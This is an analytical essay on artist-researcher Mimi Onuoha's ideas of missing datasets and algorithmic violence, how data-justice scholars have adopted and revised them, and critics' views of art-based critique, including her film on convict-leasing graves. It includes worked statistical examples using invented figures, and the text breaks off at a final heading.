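# Mimi Onuoha's influence on data justice and AI ethics, and the criticisms of her approach

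## What does Onuoha argue about missing data and power?

Mimi Onuoha (also written Ọnụọha) is a Nigerian American artist and researcher, born in 1989, who works in Brooklyn. According to Art21's profile, she earned a degree in anthropology at Princeton University and then a master's at New York University's Interactive Telecommunications Program, which combines art and technology. Her best-known work, The Library of Missing Datasets, is a filing cabinet of empty folders, each labeled with the name of a dataset she could not find.

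Her work is closely related to data justice, an approach that judges data systems by whom they empower or harm, as well as by their accuracy and fairness. In *Data justice*, Dencik and Sanchez-Monedero (2022) date its rise to the years after Edward Snowden's 2013 disclosures of mass surveillance, when public debate focused mostly on privacy and gave little attention to how unevenly data systems affect different groups. The term's meaning remains unsettled. In *'Rescuing' data justice?*, Dencik (2025) finds that regulators, companies and campaigners in Europe mostly translate it into individual rights, and argues for a more collective version.

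### What makes a dataset missing

Onuoha treats data as something people make. *What is data?* defines it as "the things that a group cares about and can measure". One group collects data about another, and the two seldom have equal power.

In an early essay, *The Point of Collection*, Onuoha (2016) shows how much data depends on who collects it by comparing two official counts of hate crimes in the United States in 2012. The FBI, which relies on reports that police agencies send in voluntarily, counted 5,796. The Bureau of Justice Statistics, which surveys victims, arrived at 293,800, about fifty times as many.

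If a group collects data on what it cares about, the gaps in its data may also be informative. In *The Library of Missing Datasets*, Onuoha (2016) uses the term "missing data sets" for "blank spots that exist in spaces that are otherwise data-saturated". She calls the word "missing" normative because it implies "both a lack and an ought", meaning that something does not exist but should.

When Onuoha calls data "missing", she implies that somebody should have collected it. In *Stories related to missing data*, she wrote, "Just because some type of data doesn't exist doesn't mean it's missing." Presumably nobody knows how many green umbrellas there are in Chicago, and nobody has much reason to care. When Onuoha began her list in 2015, she was thinking about the number of civilians killed by police, which she could not find in a country that records crime and policing in great detail.

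The claim that a dataset should exist needs its own argument, because people can agree that it doesn't exist and still disagree about whether anyone owes it to the public. Onuoha also sometimes uses the term "missing datasets" loosely. She has said that some entries on her list were datasets she could not access, and one of her folders is labeled "publicly available gun trace data", which suggests that the data exist but the public can't access them.

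### Blank cells and absent tables

Statisticians use "missing data" differently, to mean blank entries in a dataset that somebody has already collected. In a health department's hypothetical table of 1,000 deaths, for example, clerks left race blank in 50 rows. Of the 950 complete rows, 171 (18%) record a Black person. A statistician would have to estimate how many of the 1,000 people were Black.

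The answer depends on why the blanks are there. If clerks skipped the entry purely by chance, the 50 people should resemble the other 950. Eighteen per cent of 50 is 9, which gives a total of 180.

Suppose that 40 of the blanks come from one county, where 95 of the 190 complete rows record a Black person. The other 10 come from the rest of the state, where 76 of the 760 complete rows do. If the clerks' omissions within each area were unrelated to race, the best estimate is that 20 of the county's blanks and 1 of the others represent Black people. Adding these to the 171 already recorded gives a total of 192.

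But clerks may have skipped the entry more often when the dead person was Black. If they did, the complete rows are not enough to determine the true total. Without further information, it could be anywhere from 171 to 221.

Donald Rubin classified these situations in 1976. *Learning from data with structured missingness* (Mitra, McGough and colleagues, 2023) gives the formal version. Let X be the full table, R a table of the same size with a 1 for each entry present and a 0 for each blank, and φ the parameters of the process that produces the blanks.

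| Name of the situation | What the blanks depend on | Formally | Estimate in the invented example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing completely at random | Nothing in the table | p(R \| X, φ) = p(R \| φ) | 180 |
| Missing at random | Only entries that are present, such as county | p(R \| X, φ) = p(R \| X_obs, φ) | 192 |
| Missing not at random | The hidden values themselves, or factors outside the table | No simplification | 171 to 221 |

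*Missing Data*, a teaching page from the Alan Turing Institute, points out that an analyst cannot tell from the table alone whether the blanks depend on the missing values, because testing this would require those values. The analyst has to rely on knowledge of how the clerks worked.

All of these estimates depend on rows that somebody filled in. If no office ever compiled a table of deaths, there is no X, no R, and no complete rows to fill the blanks from. A researcher might still model the number of deaths from another source, but somebody must have collected that data too.

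The contrast is less sharp in practice, since people in authority can also cause blank cells through their decisions. Mitra and colleagues imagine a doctor who uses age to decide which patients to test. An analyst who then discards every incomplete row, as many machine-learning libraries do by default, would drop all the patients over 85. Onuoha made a related point in *Episode #189* of the PolicyViz podcast, telling the economist Jon Schwabish that a statistician who finds a missing value will respond very differently from a parent whose child does not show up in the data.

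### Who counted the actors on Broadway

Onuoha's most detailed example is her 2016 Quartz article, *Broadway won’t document its dramatic race problem*. It describes an industry that kept meticulous records of nearly everything except the race of its performers. The Broadway League, the trade body, tracked seats, ticket sales and cast lists, with weekly updates. It also surveyed the race and ethnicity of its audiences, but had never added that information to its cast lists.

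A Broadway League representative told Onuoha that the League had no accurate data on performers' ethnicity because it relies on people to identify their own. Onuoha observed that this had not stopped the League from asking audiences. The League still surveys audiences, and Broadway News' *Broadway League releases audience demographic report for 2024-2025* describes 20,007 paper questionnaires handed out at 52 productions, with a 55% return rate.

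The count of performers began in the spring of 2011, when the actor Pun Bandhu lost a rare lead role written for an Asian American man and wrote on Facebook that things were getting worse. The post drew nearly four hundred comments, and more than a hundred people came to a meeting. The Asian American Performers Action Coalition grew out of that meeting. Its members spent months on their first report and then produced one every year. Onuoha joined late, helped with the analysis and charts, and published the data with Quartz.

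The coalition found that white actors had held around 80% of roles on and off Broadway over seven seasons, with little change. On Broadway, they had 84.5% of roles in plays and 74% in musicals. Asian Americans had their best Broadway season in 2014–15, with 75 of 642 roles, but most of those were in a single production, The King and I. The coalition also tracked "non-traditional" casting, which means casting minority actors in parts where race does not matter to the story. It stayed near 10% of all roles for years.

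The League had the cast lists and the research staff, but actors did the counting. It is harder to establish who gained from the gap. Onuoha told Schwabish that when Asian American performers raised the problem, people answered by naming a show that had cast them. Without totals, one counterexample could end the conversation, which suited anyone who preferred to leave casting as it was. Audience data, by contrast, helped theatres make money. Nothing in her report shows that the League avoided the count to protect anyone, and her argument does not require it, because a body that has the means to count but no reason to do so will leave the same gap.

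Broadway News reports that for the 2015–16 season the coalition compiled its figures largely by looking at performers, adding self-descriptions where it found them in interviews or online biographies. The League's worry about accuracy was therefore fair. Errors from this method could easily distort the figures for small groups, though they would have to be enormous to overturn a white share of 80%. The union, Actors' Equity, has also tracked contracts and pay by race, among other categories, since 2013, according to its *Equity Publishes Hiring Bias and Wage Gap Report on Theatre*. The gap in the League's records was real, but by 2016 the coalition was not alone in trying to fill it.

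### Why datasets go missing

Onuoha drew up a list of reasons from cases like this and posted it on the code-sharing site GitHub. A course page, *From Metadata to Missing Data*, reproduces the list. Onuoha gave Schwabish an example of each reason.

1. Those with the resources to collect the data lack the incentive. Her example is the count of people killed by police, which several organisations have since put together.
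2. The data resist simple quantification. Statisticians can model how much US cash circulates abroad but can hardly track it.
3. Collection takes more work than the result seems to be worth. Many people who have suffered sexual assault decide that a record of it does not justify what they would go through in reporting it.
4. Non-existence has advantages. Some cities that issued identity cards to residents, including undocumented immigrants, chose not to keep the applicants' information, for fear of what a later government might do with it.

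Onuoha adds to the point about incentives that those who have access to a dataset are often the ones able to hide or remove it. Her 2019 prints In Absentia are about such a removal. In the early 1900s the sociologist W. E. B. Du Bois led a large survey of Black life in rural Alabama for the US government's labour statistics bureau. The bureau never published his report and later told him it was gone. Officials blamed technical faults in the data, but Du Bois believed they disliked the results.

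Powerful institutions are to blame in only some of these cases. The cities destroyed information to protect people with less power, and data on cash is missing largely because cash is hard to measure. An empty folder looks the same in every case, so a viewer has to find out why it is empty before drawing any conclusion about power. Still, Onuoha writes that the gaps typically involve issues affecting the people who are most vulnerable in a given setting.

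### Three versions of the Library

Onuoha makes a similar shift across the three versions of The Library of Missing Datasets, from naming gaps in data to asking whether anyone should fill them. Lushetich (2026), in *What is Data Art?*, dates the versions to 2016, 2018 and 2022.

In Version 1, visitors can leaf through empty folders labeled with the titles of missing datasets, such as "people excluded from public housing because of criminal records". Seen alone, the cabinet could be mistaken for a list of data to collect, as if collecting them would solve the problem.

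In *The Library of Missing Datasets 2.0* (2018), Onuoha turns to Blackness and describes Black people as "both over-collected and under-represented" in American datasets. Data is often collected about them, but they rarely have a say over who collects, owns and uses it. More data would not give them that say, since a person can appear in dozens of official records and have no power to correct any of them. The Broadway actors were in the opposite position because they collected the data about themselves. Onuoha told Schwabish that such cases are very rare.

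Version 3 is a smaller, locked cabinet. On her website, Onuoha describes its contents as high-risk datasets whose existence could endanger the people in them. She had encountered this risk outside her art, when a group of undocumented restaurant workers talked with her about documenting how many they were and how little they earned. They decided against it, concluding that the figures might help in the long run but would expose them in the short run. "It's missing, that doesn't mean it should be filled," Onuoha told Schwabish.

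That is in tension with her definition of a missing dataset as one that should exist. The two can be reconciled by reading "should" as a claim about what would exist in better circumstances. A decent labour market would have honest figures on restaurant pay, and workers could supply them without risk. Until then, the people at risk have good reason to refuse. Data justice scholars also allow for this kind of refusal. Taylor (2017), in *What is data justice?*, defines the idea as fairness in how people are "made visible, represented and treated" through their data, and Dencik and Sanchez-Monedero take her framework to include a right to withdraw from a database as well as a right to be seen in one.

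Onuoha wrote in 2018 that there will be missing datasets as long as people sort the world into categories, because some things will not fit. She repeated the point in a conversation with Navaroli (2025) in *Through to Thriving*, saying that turning the world into data is a deliberate process that cannot capture everything.

### Algorithmic violence

Onuoha is well known for her work on missing datasets, the information that institutions fail to record, and for the term "algorithmic violence", which concerns how they use the records they have. In *On Algorithmic Violence*, Onuoha (2017) defines the term as the harm that an automated system does "by preventing people from meeting their basic needs". She offers it as a first step towards a vocabulary for newer, data-driven forms of inequality.

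The definition closely follows the older idea of "structural violence", a term the Norwegian sociologist Johan Galtung introduced in 1969. It refers to the harm done when social arrangements keep people from meeting their needs, even if nobody physically attacks them. The idea became common in anthropology, Onuoha's first field, and in public health. *Structural Violence and Clinical Medicine* (Farmer, Nizeye and colleagues, 2006) describes it as "the social structures that put people in harm's way", and uses it to explain how poverty and racism affect people living with HIV in the United States and Rwanda.

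Onuoha keeps the test of unmet needs and applies it to software. In a hypothetical case, a welfare office installs a program that stops payments to anyone whose file looks irregular, and a family goes without food. This could happen without any official wishing the family harm and without the program making an error, since it may have applied a harsh rule exactly as written. Under Onuoha's definition, the hunger would still be violence even if the program passed a test of accuracy.

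It is harder to say how much of the harm comes from the algorithm, because the family might also have gone hungry if a human clerk had applied the same rule. Onuoha does not try to separate the algorithm's effects from the rule's. She told Gilliams, in *Dismantling The House Tech Built*, that the new systems "interlock and operate on top of" long-standing forms of structural violence. This description is plausible, but it does little to help an investigator work out what would change if the office switched the program off.

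In the same interview, she warned that neatly showing how a model that discriminates against women does or does not include them turns "a difficult predicament into a problem to be solved". For example, an engineer can add women's records to a hiring model's training data until it recommends women as often as men. This may matter a great deal to a woman who now gets an interview, but it does not address why the employer had so few women's records or what happens to her after she takes the job.

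## How have scholars used and revised her ideas?

In *Data Feminism* (2020), which applies feminist thought to data science, Catherine D'Ignazio and Lauren Klein made Onuoha's Library part of a larger argument about power. They discuss it after several examples of biased data. In one, Joy Buolamwini, then a graduate student at MIT, found that a dataset widely used to test facial-recognition software was 78% male and 84% white. She and the computer scientist Timnit Gebru then showed that commercial systems were up to 44 times more likely to misclassify darker-skinned women than lighter-skinned men.

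D'Ignazio and Klein trace such failures to a "privilege hazard": people whom a system serves well are badly placed to notice whom it harms. They use the Library to argue that the same hazard leaves some data uncollected. Uncollected data is a harder problem than the kind of lopsided dataset Buolamwini checked, because researchers have no dataset to examine.

### From naming a gap to filling it

D'Ignazio and Klein connect the Library to the "matrix of domination", a term the sociologist Patricia Hill Collins introduced in 1990 for how racism, sexism and other kinds of oppression combine across four areas of life, or "domains". Their main example is the poor official data on femicide, the gender-related killing of women and girls, in Mexico.

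| Domain | What it covers | Femicide data in Mexico |
|---|---|---|
| Structural | Laws and policies | The law recognises the crime, but no specific policy makes agencies collect adequate information |
| Disciplinary | How officials apply the law | Authorities fail to investigate, defer responsibility and blame victims |
| Hegemonic | Culture, media and ideas | After a student's killing in 2017, Mexico City prosecutors posted that she drank, took drugs and lived with her boyfriend |
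| Interpersonal | Individual experience | Men kill women, including trans women |

The matrix helps to explain why a gap lasts. Onuoha points to missing incentives, and D'Ignazio and Klein add that officials can keep neglecting the data because the law does not penalise them and much of the public does not object.

They also make a broader claim than Onuoha does, calling missing data "a regular and expected outcome" in all societies with unequal power relations. In their caption to a photograph of the Library, they attribute its gaps to bias, lack of will and "structural disregard". That explanation does not fit two of Onuoha's own examples: cash circulating abroad and the identity-card records that some cities chose not to keep.

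Onuoha leaves her folders empty, but D'Ignazio and Klein also discuss people who tried to fill similar gaps. The newsroom ProPublica lacked comprehensive data on women who die in pregnancy and childbirth, so it asked the public to help name the estimated 700 to 900 who died in the United States in 2016. By 2019 it had identified 140 of them, or between 16% and 20%.

D'Ignazio and Klein overstate the gap when they write that "nobody was counting" these deaths. The estimate of 700 to 900 already existed, and they quote the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention as reporting in 2017 that Black women were over three times more likely than white women to die from such causes. The United States did lack good data, and it had no national system for tracking complications in childbirth, although it had one for hip replacements.

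Their other example is María Salguero, who has mapped femicides in Mexico since 2016 and had logged more than 5,000 when they wrote. She works from news reports and tips from the public, and records details such as the victim's name, age and relationship to the killer. The work is unpaid and can take three or four hours a day. People have used the map to help find missing women, and Salguero has testified about the killings before Mexico's Congress.

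The map is an example of counterdata, which people collect themselves to contest what a powerful institution records or leaves out. It will miss any killing that no newspaper reports and nobody sends in. Better information has not been enough to stop the killings. A government commission produced fourteen volumes on femicide, and an international court ruled against Mexico in 2009, yet D'Ignazio and Klein report that deaths continued to rise in Ciudad Juárez, the border city where the killings first drew worldwide attention.

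### Who demands the data, and from whom

D'Ignazio and Klein returned to the subject in *Missing Data* (2024), an essay written with the researcher Alessandra Jungs de Almeida for the research institute Data & Society. The three quote Onuoha's definition and place their own in the same tradition. Theirs is wider because it also covers data that is sparse, badly maintained, contested, hard to access or deliberately removed, so it would include the gun trace data on Onuoha's list.

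Several of their cases begin with people demanding information from a state. In 1980, human rights groups petitioned Argentina's military dictatorship to publish a list of the people it had detained and made disappear. More than 12,000 people signed. After the dictatorship fell, the new government ran its own search, starting with about 7,000 names that the Brazil-based group CLAMOR had collected. It listed 8,961 people. Campaigners still contest that list and put the number of disappeared at 30,000.

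Governments can also create gaps by removing data they have published. During Donald Trump's first term, the US Environmental Protection Agency deleted pages on climate change and cut off access to 20% of its website. Volunteers had begun copying government environmental data in 2016, and by the end of 2017 one group had archived 200 terabytes.

The clearest case of counterdata contributing to a change in the law is from Argentina. Socorristas en Red, a feminist network, supported and interviewed 38,116 women seeking abortions between 2014 and 2019, when abortion was mostly illegal and official data was scarce. It published the results in April 2020, and Argentina legalised abortion that year. Jungs de Almeida and colleagues say the data contributed to the change, along with the network's other work and that of other organisations. They quote D'Ignazio's finding that "absolutely zero" of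 the groups counting femicides believe data alone can bring social change.

The essay's main revision is to Onuoha's definition of "missing", which combines a fact about a dataset with a judgement that it ought to exist. Jungs de Almeida and colleagues write that missing data is "not always a bad thing, nor always a good thing", and advise readers to look instead at who is demanding it from whom. They treat being missing as a relation between two groups, one of which wants data that the other has not provided.

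Brazil's records of police killings fit both definitions. Each of the 26 states records how many people its police kill but does not publish the figures, so journalists and a public security organisation obtain them through an access-to-information law. In 2021, 11 states either did not collect or did not share the victims' race. In the other states' data, 81.5% of the victims were Black. Onuoha could say that these records should exist because the public needs them to judge how police treat Black people. The 2024 essay adds who is demanding them and which governments have failed to respond.

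But the existence of a demand doesn't show that it is justified. The essay plainly treats this one as justified, since it calls the gap "strategic" and says it lets the state avoid scrutiny of racist killings. That is both a moral judgement and a claim about motive, which the figures cannot establish. All the states belong to the same unequal country, so inequality alone does not explain why 15 of them released the data and 11 did not.

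The case also mixes two kinds of gap. According to the headline of the cited news report, the 11 states do not release *complete* data on race, so some of the gaps may be statistical missing data. Either way, the 81.5% figure describes only the victims whose race was available, and a researcher could extend it to the rest only by assuming they were similar.

The two definitions conflict in the case of a database of missing and murdered Indigenous people that Annita Lucchesi's organisation maintains. The US government has asked for access several times. Each time, the organisation consulted the families, who all felt that it should not share the information. Lucchesi says the work is about "sovereignty and kinship" and does not aim to cooperate with the state.

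This data is not a missing dataset in Onuoha's sense, because it exists and the families deny that the government ought to have it. Jungs de Almeida and colleagues consider it missing from the government's point of view, and think the families are right to withhold it. Their view accommodates protective refusal more easily than Onuoha's definition does.

However, the relational definition would also cover a company that hides its pollution records from a regulator, and nothing in it separates that company from Lucchesi's organisation. To tell them apart, a reader has to decide whether the regulator or the government was entitled to the data, and the essay relies on such judgements when it ties its concept to social justice. The relational definition therefore still needs a normative judgement, but about who is entitled to demand data rather than, as in Onuoha's definition, which datasets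 ought to exist. This is an improvement, because it prompts the reader to ask who would receive the data before deciding whether it should exist.

### When being counted is dangerous

An obvious objection to any list of missing datasets is that filling the gaps could hurt people. In *Data Feminism*, D'Ignazio and Klein call this the paradox of exposure, in which the people with most to gain from being counted are also in the most danger from it. Their example is a proposal to ask about citizenship in the 2020 US census. Undocumented immigrants who answered might fear deportation. If they avoided the census, their communities would get less federal money and political representation, which would also affect their documented neighbours.

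Being in a database can also do harm without bringing any benefit. Jungs de Almeida and colleagues cite the sociologist Ruha Benjamin on gang databases in California, where 87% of the people listed are Black or Latinx. Being listed exposes them to more surveillance and a greater risk of police violence. They are already in the state's data, so a campaign for better representation would not help them.

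The information scholar Anna Lauren Hoffmann also criticises inclusion as a goal, arguing in *Terms of Inclusion* (2021) that calls to include marginalised people in data systems can reinforce the power of those who run them. A deal described in *Data Feminism* shows how this might happen. CloudWalk, a Chinese company, needed more images of African faces for its facial-recognition software, and Zimbabwe's government agreed to supply them in return for a national facial database and surveillance equipment for airports, railways and bus stations. The software might recognise Black faces more accurately as a result, but Zimbabweans would gain no say in how a government with a poor human rights record used it.

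Onuoha had anticipated part of this objection. By 2018, two years before *Data Feminism*, her published reasons for missing data included the advantages of non-existence, and Jungs de Almeida and colleagues cite her when they discuss communities that withhold data to protect themselves. The locked third cabinet, from 2022, makes the point more directly and is a good answer to anyone who thinks she wants every folder filled. A lock also represents Lucchesi's database better than an empty folder would, because that data exists.

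The cabinet is less helpful for deciding when to withhold data. Lucchesi could consult the families, and they agreed. Undocumented immigrants facing a census have no such consultation, and each person who goes uncounted may cost others money. D'Ignazio and Klein offer more practical guidance. They suggest that, depending on the risk, researchers might make questions about gender optional, leave them out, or keep to two categories to avoid exposing anyone. A public health survey of people with HIV in England and Wales, for example, offered more than two genders and let people decline to answer.

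Hoffmann's criticism also goes further than the cabinet, because keeping people out of a harmful system leaves its owners free to run it as before. Onuoha comes closer to answering Hoffmann in the second version of the Library, where she focuses on control over data but does not explain how people could gain it.

### Other uses of her work

Many texts use Onuoha's work mainly as an example. *The Short Anthropological Guide to the Study of Ethical AI* (2020) draws on her list of missing datasets, such as poverty and employment statistics that include prisoners, and figures on trans people killed or injured in hate crimes. *Advancing Data Justice Research and Practice* (2022), a literature review, goes further and names her project among those that "paved the way" for more inclusive work on data justice. It also names *Data Feminism* and Buolamwini's organisation, the Algorithmic Justice League,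 so it does not single out what Onuoha contributed.

Some of these texts turn her idea into a more familiar technical problem. *Data Justice Stories* (2022), a collection of case studies, gives her four reasons in full but first presents missing data as a cause of unrepresentative training data. *A Critical Field Guide for Working with Machine Learning Datasets* (2025) mentions the Library in its advice on blank and "NaN" (not a number) entries. It sensibly tells readers to ask what a blank might mean, and to consider consulting the people in the data before deleting or filling anything, but the Library is not about this kind of statistical missing data.

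Jonathan Gray's *data not found* comes closest to using her work as a method. Gray released it in 2023 alongside *What do data portals do?*, an article on the websites where governments publish data. *data not found* opens with a quotation from Onuoha and, like her Library, catalogues what is missing, but its entries are unmet requests that members of the public made on official data portals.

Gray therefore does not have to decide alone what should be on the list. In *"data not found" in CURSOR mag* (2025), Gray rejects a "top down, one-size-fits-all view about what data should exist". This is close to the relational view in the 2024 essay and has the same weakness. A failed request shows that somebody wanted the data, but somebody might also want trivial data, such as the number of green umbrellas in Chicago.

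The requests are not a representative sample of what people want to know. In the readme for *data not found*, Gray explains that some portals do not publish requests and that the collection leaves out duplicates and requests containing personal details. A larger bias probably comes from who makes requests at all. The undocumented restaurant workers who spoke to Onuoha about their pay would have had good reason not to write to a government website.

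Scholars have also taken up her other main term, algorithmic violence. Andersen (2025), in *Wrapped Up in the Cis-Tem*, quotes her definition and extends it into a framework for studying how trans people experience algorithms. Three trans people in England answered prompts about their lives online, and Andersen sorted their answers into themes. One participant, Wendy, described how social media feeds can draw viewers towards ever more transphobic videos. Andersen supports this with a test by the monitoring group Media Matters, in which a user interacted with anti-trans content and 103 of the first 400 videos TikTok then recommended were also anti-trans.

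Three accounts can show what such harm feels like but not how common it is, and Andersen does not generalise from them. One claim is also hard to confirm. August, another participant, suspected that a white man who was not trans would reach more people with the same work, but also said, "I have no idea if my own reach is being hindered". Andersen cites other research that found heavier censorship of queer content, which makes the suspicion reasonable but does not show that August's reach was reduced.

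Andersen's extension changes Onuoha's idea in two ways. Onuoha's test is whether a system keeps people from meeting basic needs. Andersen includes fear, exhaustion and lost reach, and does not always say which need is at stake. Andersen also argues that an error falling disproportionately on one group is "intentional". Onuoha's definition does not depend on intention. This is one of its strengths, because an investigator can apply it without proving what a programmer or official had in mind.

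The law scholar Kristina Irion raised a similar worry about stretching the term in *Toward a Critique of Algorithmic Violence* (Bellanova, Irion and colleagues, 2021), which does not cite Onuoha. Irion asked whether scholars should keep "violence" for algorithms that "mean and do harm", and warned that the criticism loses its meaning if no non-violent alternative exists. Limiting the word to intended harm would exclude many of the cases Onuoha cares about. Onuoha's test of basic needs is a better limit, if those who borrow the term keep to it.

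| Kind of use | Where | What they take from Onuoha |
|---|---|---|
| Illustration | *Data Feminism*; *The Short Anthropological Guide to the Study of Ethical AI*; *Advancing Data Justice Research and Practice*; *Data Justice Stories*; *A Critical Field Guide for Working with Machine Learning Datasets* | The Library or her list, as an example of data that nobody collected |
| Definition | Jungs de Almeida and colleagues; Andersen | Her meaning of "missing" or "algorithmic violence", which they then revise |
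| Method | Gray | A catalogue of absent data, rebuilt from public requests |

### How much did she influence?

These citations show that scholars found Onuoha's work useful, but they might have thought the same without it. D'Ignazio and Klein co-wrote both of the most developed uses of her ideas about missing data, so the two are not independent evidence of her influence. Gray lists three of her works as sources for *data not found*, alongside *Data Feminism* and several studies of data activism.

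The practice of counting what authorities ignore is much older than Onuoha's work. In 1895 the journalist Ida B. Wells published statistics on lynching in the United States, with evidence that the accusations used to justify the killings were mostly false. D'Ignazio and Klein describe Salguero's map as in the spirit of Wells. Salguero began the map in 2016, the year of the first Library, and nothing in their account suggests that she got the idea from Onuoha.

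Her influence is easier to see in the language scholars use. Jungs de Almeida and colleagues start from her definition, then change it, and Andersen builds on her account of algorithmic violence. Wells and CLAMOR had each compiled a record that a government had failed to provide. Onuoha grouped many such absences under one name, which made it easier for later writers to discuss them as a general problem.

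## What can art-based critique achieve, and what do its critics say?

Art-based critique uses artworks to question how a technology works and whom it serves. Scholars can adopt Onuoha's terms without seeing her art, so her influence on their language is poor evidence of what the art itself can do. Her film Ground Truths (2025) is a good test case because she set out to build the technology she was questioning.

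### The grave in Sugar Land

In 2018, the school district in Sugar Land, Texas, where Onuoha grew up, unearthed the remains of 95 Black people while building a new school. They were victims of convict leasing who had died between 1879 and 1909. Under this system, Southern states convicted mostly Black people of petty or invented crimes and rented out their labour to planters and industrialists. Some residents had insisted for years that the city had this history, but others had dismissed them. In an account for the Mozilla Foundation, one of the project's funders, Onuoha asked why people would accept only bones as proof.

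She suspected that the grave was part of a national pattern. From mid-2019 she worked with Patrick Ball, a statistician at the Human Rights Data Analysis Group, on a machine-learning model to estimate how likely other places were to contain similar graves. In 2016 she had reported for Quartz on the group's model of which Mexican counties were most likely to contain hidden graves of missing people. The Mozilla account describes a search across the United States, while the film is about Texas.

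Researchers give a model of this kind facts about some counties that have graves and some that do not. The model finds the combination of facts that best separates the two groups, then uses it to estimate the probability that each other county has graves. Onuoha told Gilliams that the predictors included an area's demographics, historical population, land, industry, census data and documented racial violence. Eighteen research aides helped gather material from archives, databases and oral accounts. At best, the model could identify a likely county, but not where in the county the graves were.

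The hardest task was confirming that a county had no graves, because that would mean searching all of its land, while one excavation can prove that a grave exists. Onuoha considered digging impossible. She phoned many counties to ask whether convict leasing had taken place there. Some people said no, but she could not tell whether they knew the answer or did not want to talk about it.

### Working through a soft zero

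If a researcher enters those answers as zeros, they are soft zeros. According to Creative Capital's *Awardee Events*, some statisticians use the term for values that "appear as nothing" without confirmation that nothing was there. An analyst can at least tell from a blank cell that something is unknown, but a soft zero looks like a finding.

Suppose a state has 100 counties, of which 30 have graves, but only 10 of those 30 have recorded them. A model that treats every other county as zero would estimate that 10% of counties have graves, when 30% do. Of the 90 counties treated as zero, 20 have graves, but the data doesn't distinguish them from the 70 that don't.

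A model whose estimates are too low everywhere may still be useful. Suppose 40 of the counties once had large plantations, and graves are more common there. If every county with a grave has the same one-in-three chance of having recorded it, the model's estimates for both kinds of county are too low by the same factor, so it still correctly estimates that the plantation counties are six times as likely as the others to have a grave.

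Suppose instead that graves are equally common everywhere, but people in half the counties are more willing to admit their past. The model then rates those counties as nine times as likely to have a grave. Its ratings reflect where people admit to graves, so anyone who followed them would search where people were already willing to talk.

| Invented group | Counties | With graves | Recorded | Real rate | Model's rate |
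|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal recording: plantation counties | 40 | 24 | 8 | 60% | 20% |
| Equal recording: other counties | 60 | 6 | 2 | 10% | 3.3% |
| Unequal recording: open counties | 50 | 15 | 9 | 30% | 18% |
| Unequal recording: reticent counties | 50 | 15 | 1 | 30% | 2% |

If x stands for the facts about a county, and no county has recorded a grave that isn't there, then:

p(recorded | x) = p(grave | x) × p(recorded | grave, x)

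Dividing the model's rate by the last term gives the real rate. The open counties recorded 9 of 15, or 60%, so their real rate is 18% divided by 60%, or 30%. Researchers can therefore correct the model's rate if they can estimate how likely each kind of county is to record a grave that it has, but they can't get that estimate from the list of recorded graves.

Thoroughly searching a random sample of counties would give an estimate of how many have graves, but Onuoha had ruled out digging. Another way is to compare two independent sources. Suppose archives identify 10 counties with graves, oral histories identify 12, and 4 counties appear in both. The oral histories then include 4 of the archives' 10 counties, or 40%. If they include 40% of all counties with graves, the total is 12 divided by 0.4, which is 30. This method estimates the number of counties but doesn't identify them, and the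 estimate is too low if the same counties tend to be missing from both sources, because the sources then overlap more. With 8 counties in common, for example, the estimate would be 15.

### What reviewers made of the film

Onuoha made the model's failure part of her subject in the 16-minute film *Soft Zeros*. On her website, she calls the film "docufiction" and describes a project that becomes less stable the deeper she goes. She showed it at the Secession, a gallery in Vienna, from November 2025 to February 2026, in an exhibition of the same name.

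*Collective Forgetting* (Hugill, 2026) describes seven steps in the film. Onuoha studies the history of convict leasing, writes code, and sees it fail because of the soft zeros. She then breaks down and accepts what she already believed about slavery's survival in American prisons. She walks through a forest with a shovel between the phone calls and the archives, and eventually buries her research.

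Hugill considered the film the best work in the show and its lesson universal. Hugill's one reservation was about another work, a room with a large mound covered in artificial turf, which made its point about buried history with a "(perhaps too) heavy hand". Vogel, in *Cevdet Erek, Mimi Ọnụọha, Duane Linklater*, mostly describes Onuoha's exhibition, including barrier tape printed with excuses such as "No one told me". Vogel's objections are to Linklater's work in the same building, which seemed too cryptic.

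Hugill also takes the phone calls as evidence of an institutional cover-up. Onuoha was more careful when she told Gilliams that some of the people she called might not have known. A clerk who has never heard of convict leasing may give the same answer as one who is hiding it. A viewer who assumes every "no" conceals a grave makes the reverse of the model's mistake, and would be wrong about 70 counties out of 90 in the invented state.

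Onuoha's work appears to have drawn no sustained published criticism. Critics raised the objections below against other artists or this kind of art in general, and the objections apply to her work only where it has the features they criticized.

### Art changes no rule

Onuoha accepts that a film cannot stop a police force from using facial recognition. In November 2025 she told Navaroli that she did not expect an artist to be the one "hammering out bans on facial recognition", and called such policy work deep and important. She described artists and policy practitioners as "different parts of the same body", both of them needed. She sees the artist's role as bearing witness and helping other people face reality.

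The comparison to a body is appealing but imperfect, because a body coordinates its limbs, while nothing ensures that a legislator will see a film or act on it. Counterdata at least gives campaigners figures to show legislators.

The art project most likely to have had a direct effect is ImageNet Roulette (2019), by the researcher Kate Crawford and the artist Trevor Paglen. People uploaded selfies and saw how an AI trained on ImageNet, a widely used collection of labeled images, classified them. Many of the labels were insulting. In *Value in, garbage out*, Lossin (2025) credits the publicity with the withdrawal of ImageNet's data on people. The publicity may have contributed, but ImageNet's own researchers had already spent about a year reviewing its categories for people.

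Art can also make something people half know harder to deny. In *Ways of Knowing Roundtable*, Bishop, Guagnini and colleagues discuss Forensic Architecture, a research group that investigates state violence and exhibits its findings. The curator Cuauhtémoc Medina said its project on the students who disappeared from Ayotzinapa had shown that the Mexican army took part. The artist Nicolás Guagnini answered that Mexicans more or less knew this already, and that the work moved people by confirming it. Some people in Sugar Land were in a similar position before 2018, but an excavation convinced their neighbours, and Ground Truths cannot confirm another grave.

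### Docufiction is hard to check

Viewers of a docufiction cannot easily tell which scenes happened as shown. Viewers of this one may also struggle to find out how far work on the model progressed. Briefly's *Using AI, Mimi Onuoha Reminds Us That We Don't Know What We Don't Know*, a summary of an ARTnews article, describes the film as a display of the model's results, while Hugill describes code that broke down. Onuoha wrote in the Mozilla account that the model would be "mathematically and computationally sound", and told Gilliams that "it was always meant to be an impossible model". Both statements could be true, since sound code can still lack the data it needs, but viewers cannot learn from either how well the model performed.

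Artists have reasons for adding invented material to a damaged archive. *Tongueless Whispers*, an essay on other Black moving-image artists, defends what it calls "aesthetic counterforensics", the use of performance, ritual and reenactment to contest official standards of evidence. This defence is persuasive when a film conveys something that records leave out, such as grief, but weaker when the question is factual, such as what a county office said on the phone. In the roundtable, Medina observed that the wish to get outside the official account also drives conspiracy theories.

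The argument about soft zeros holds even if Onuoha staged every scene, because anyone can redo the arithmetic. A claim that particular counties are hiding something would need more evidence, starting with a list of the offices she called and what each one told her.

### Leaving the synthesis to the viewer

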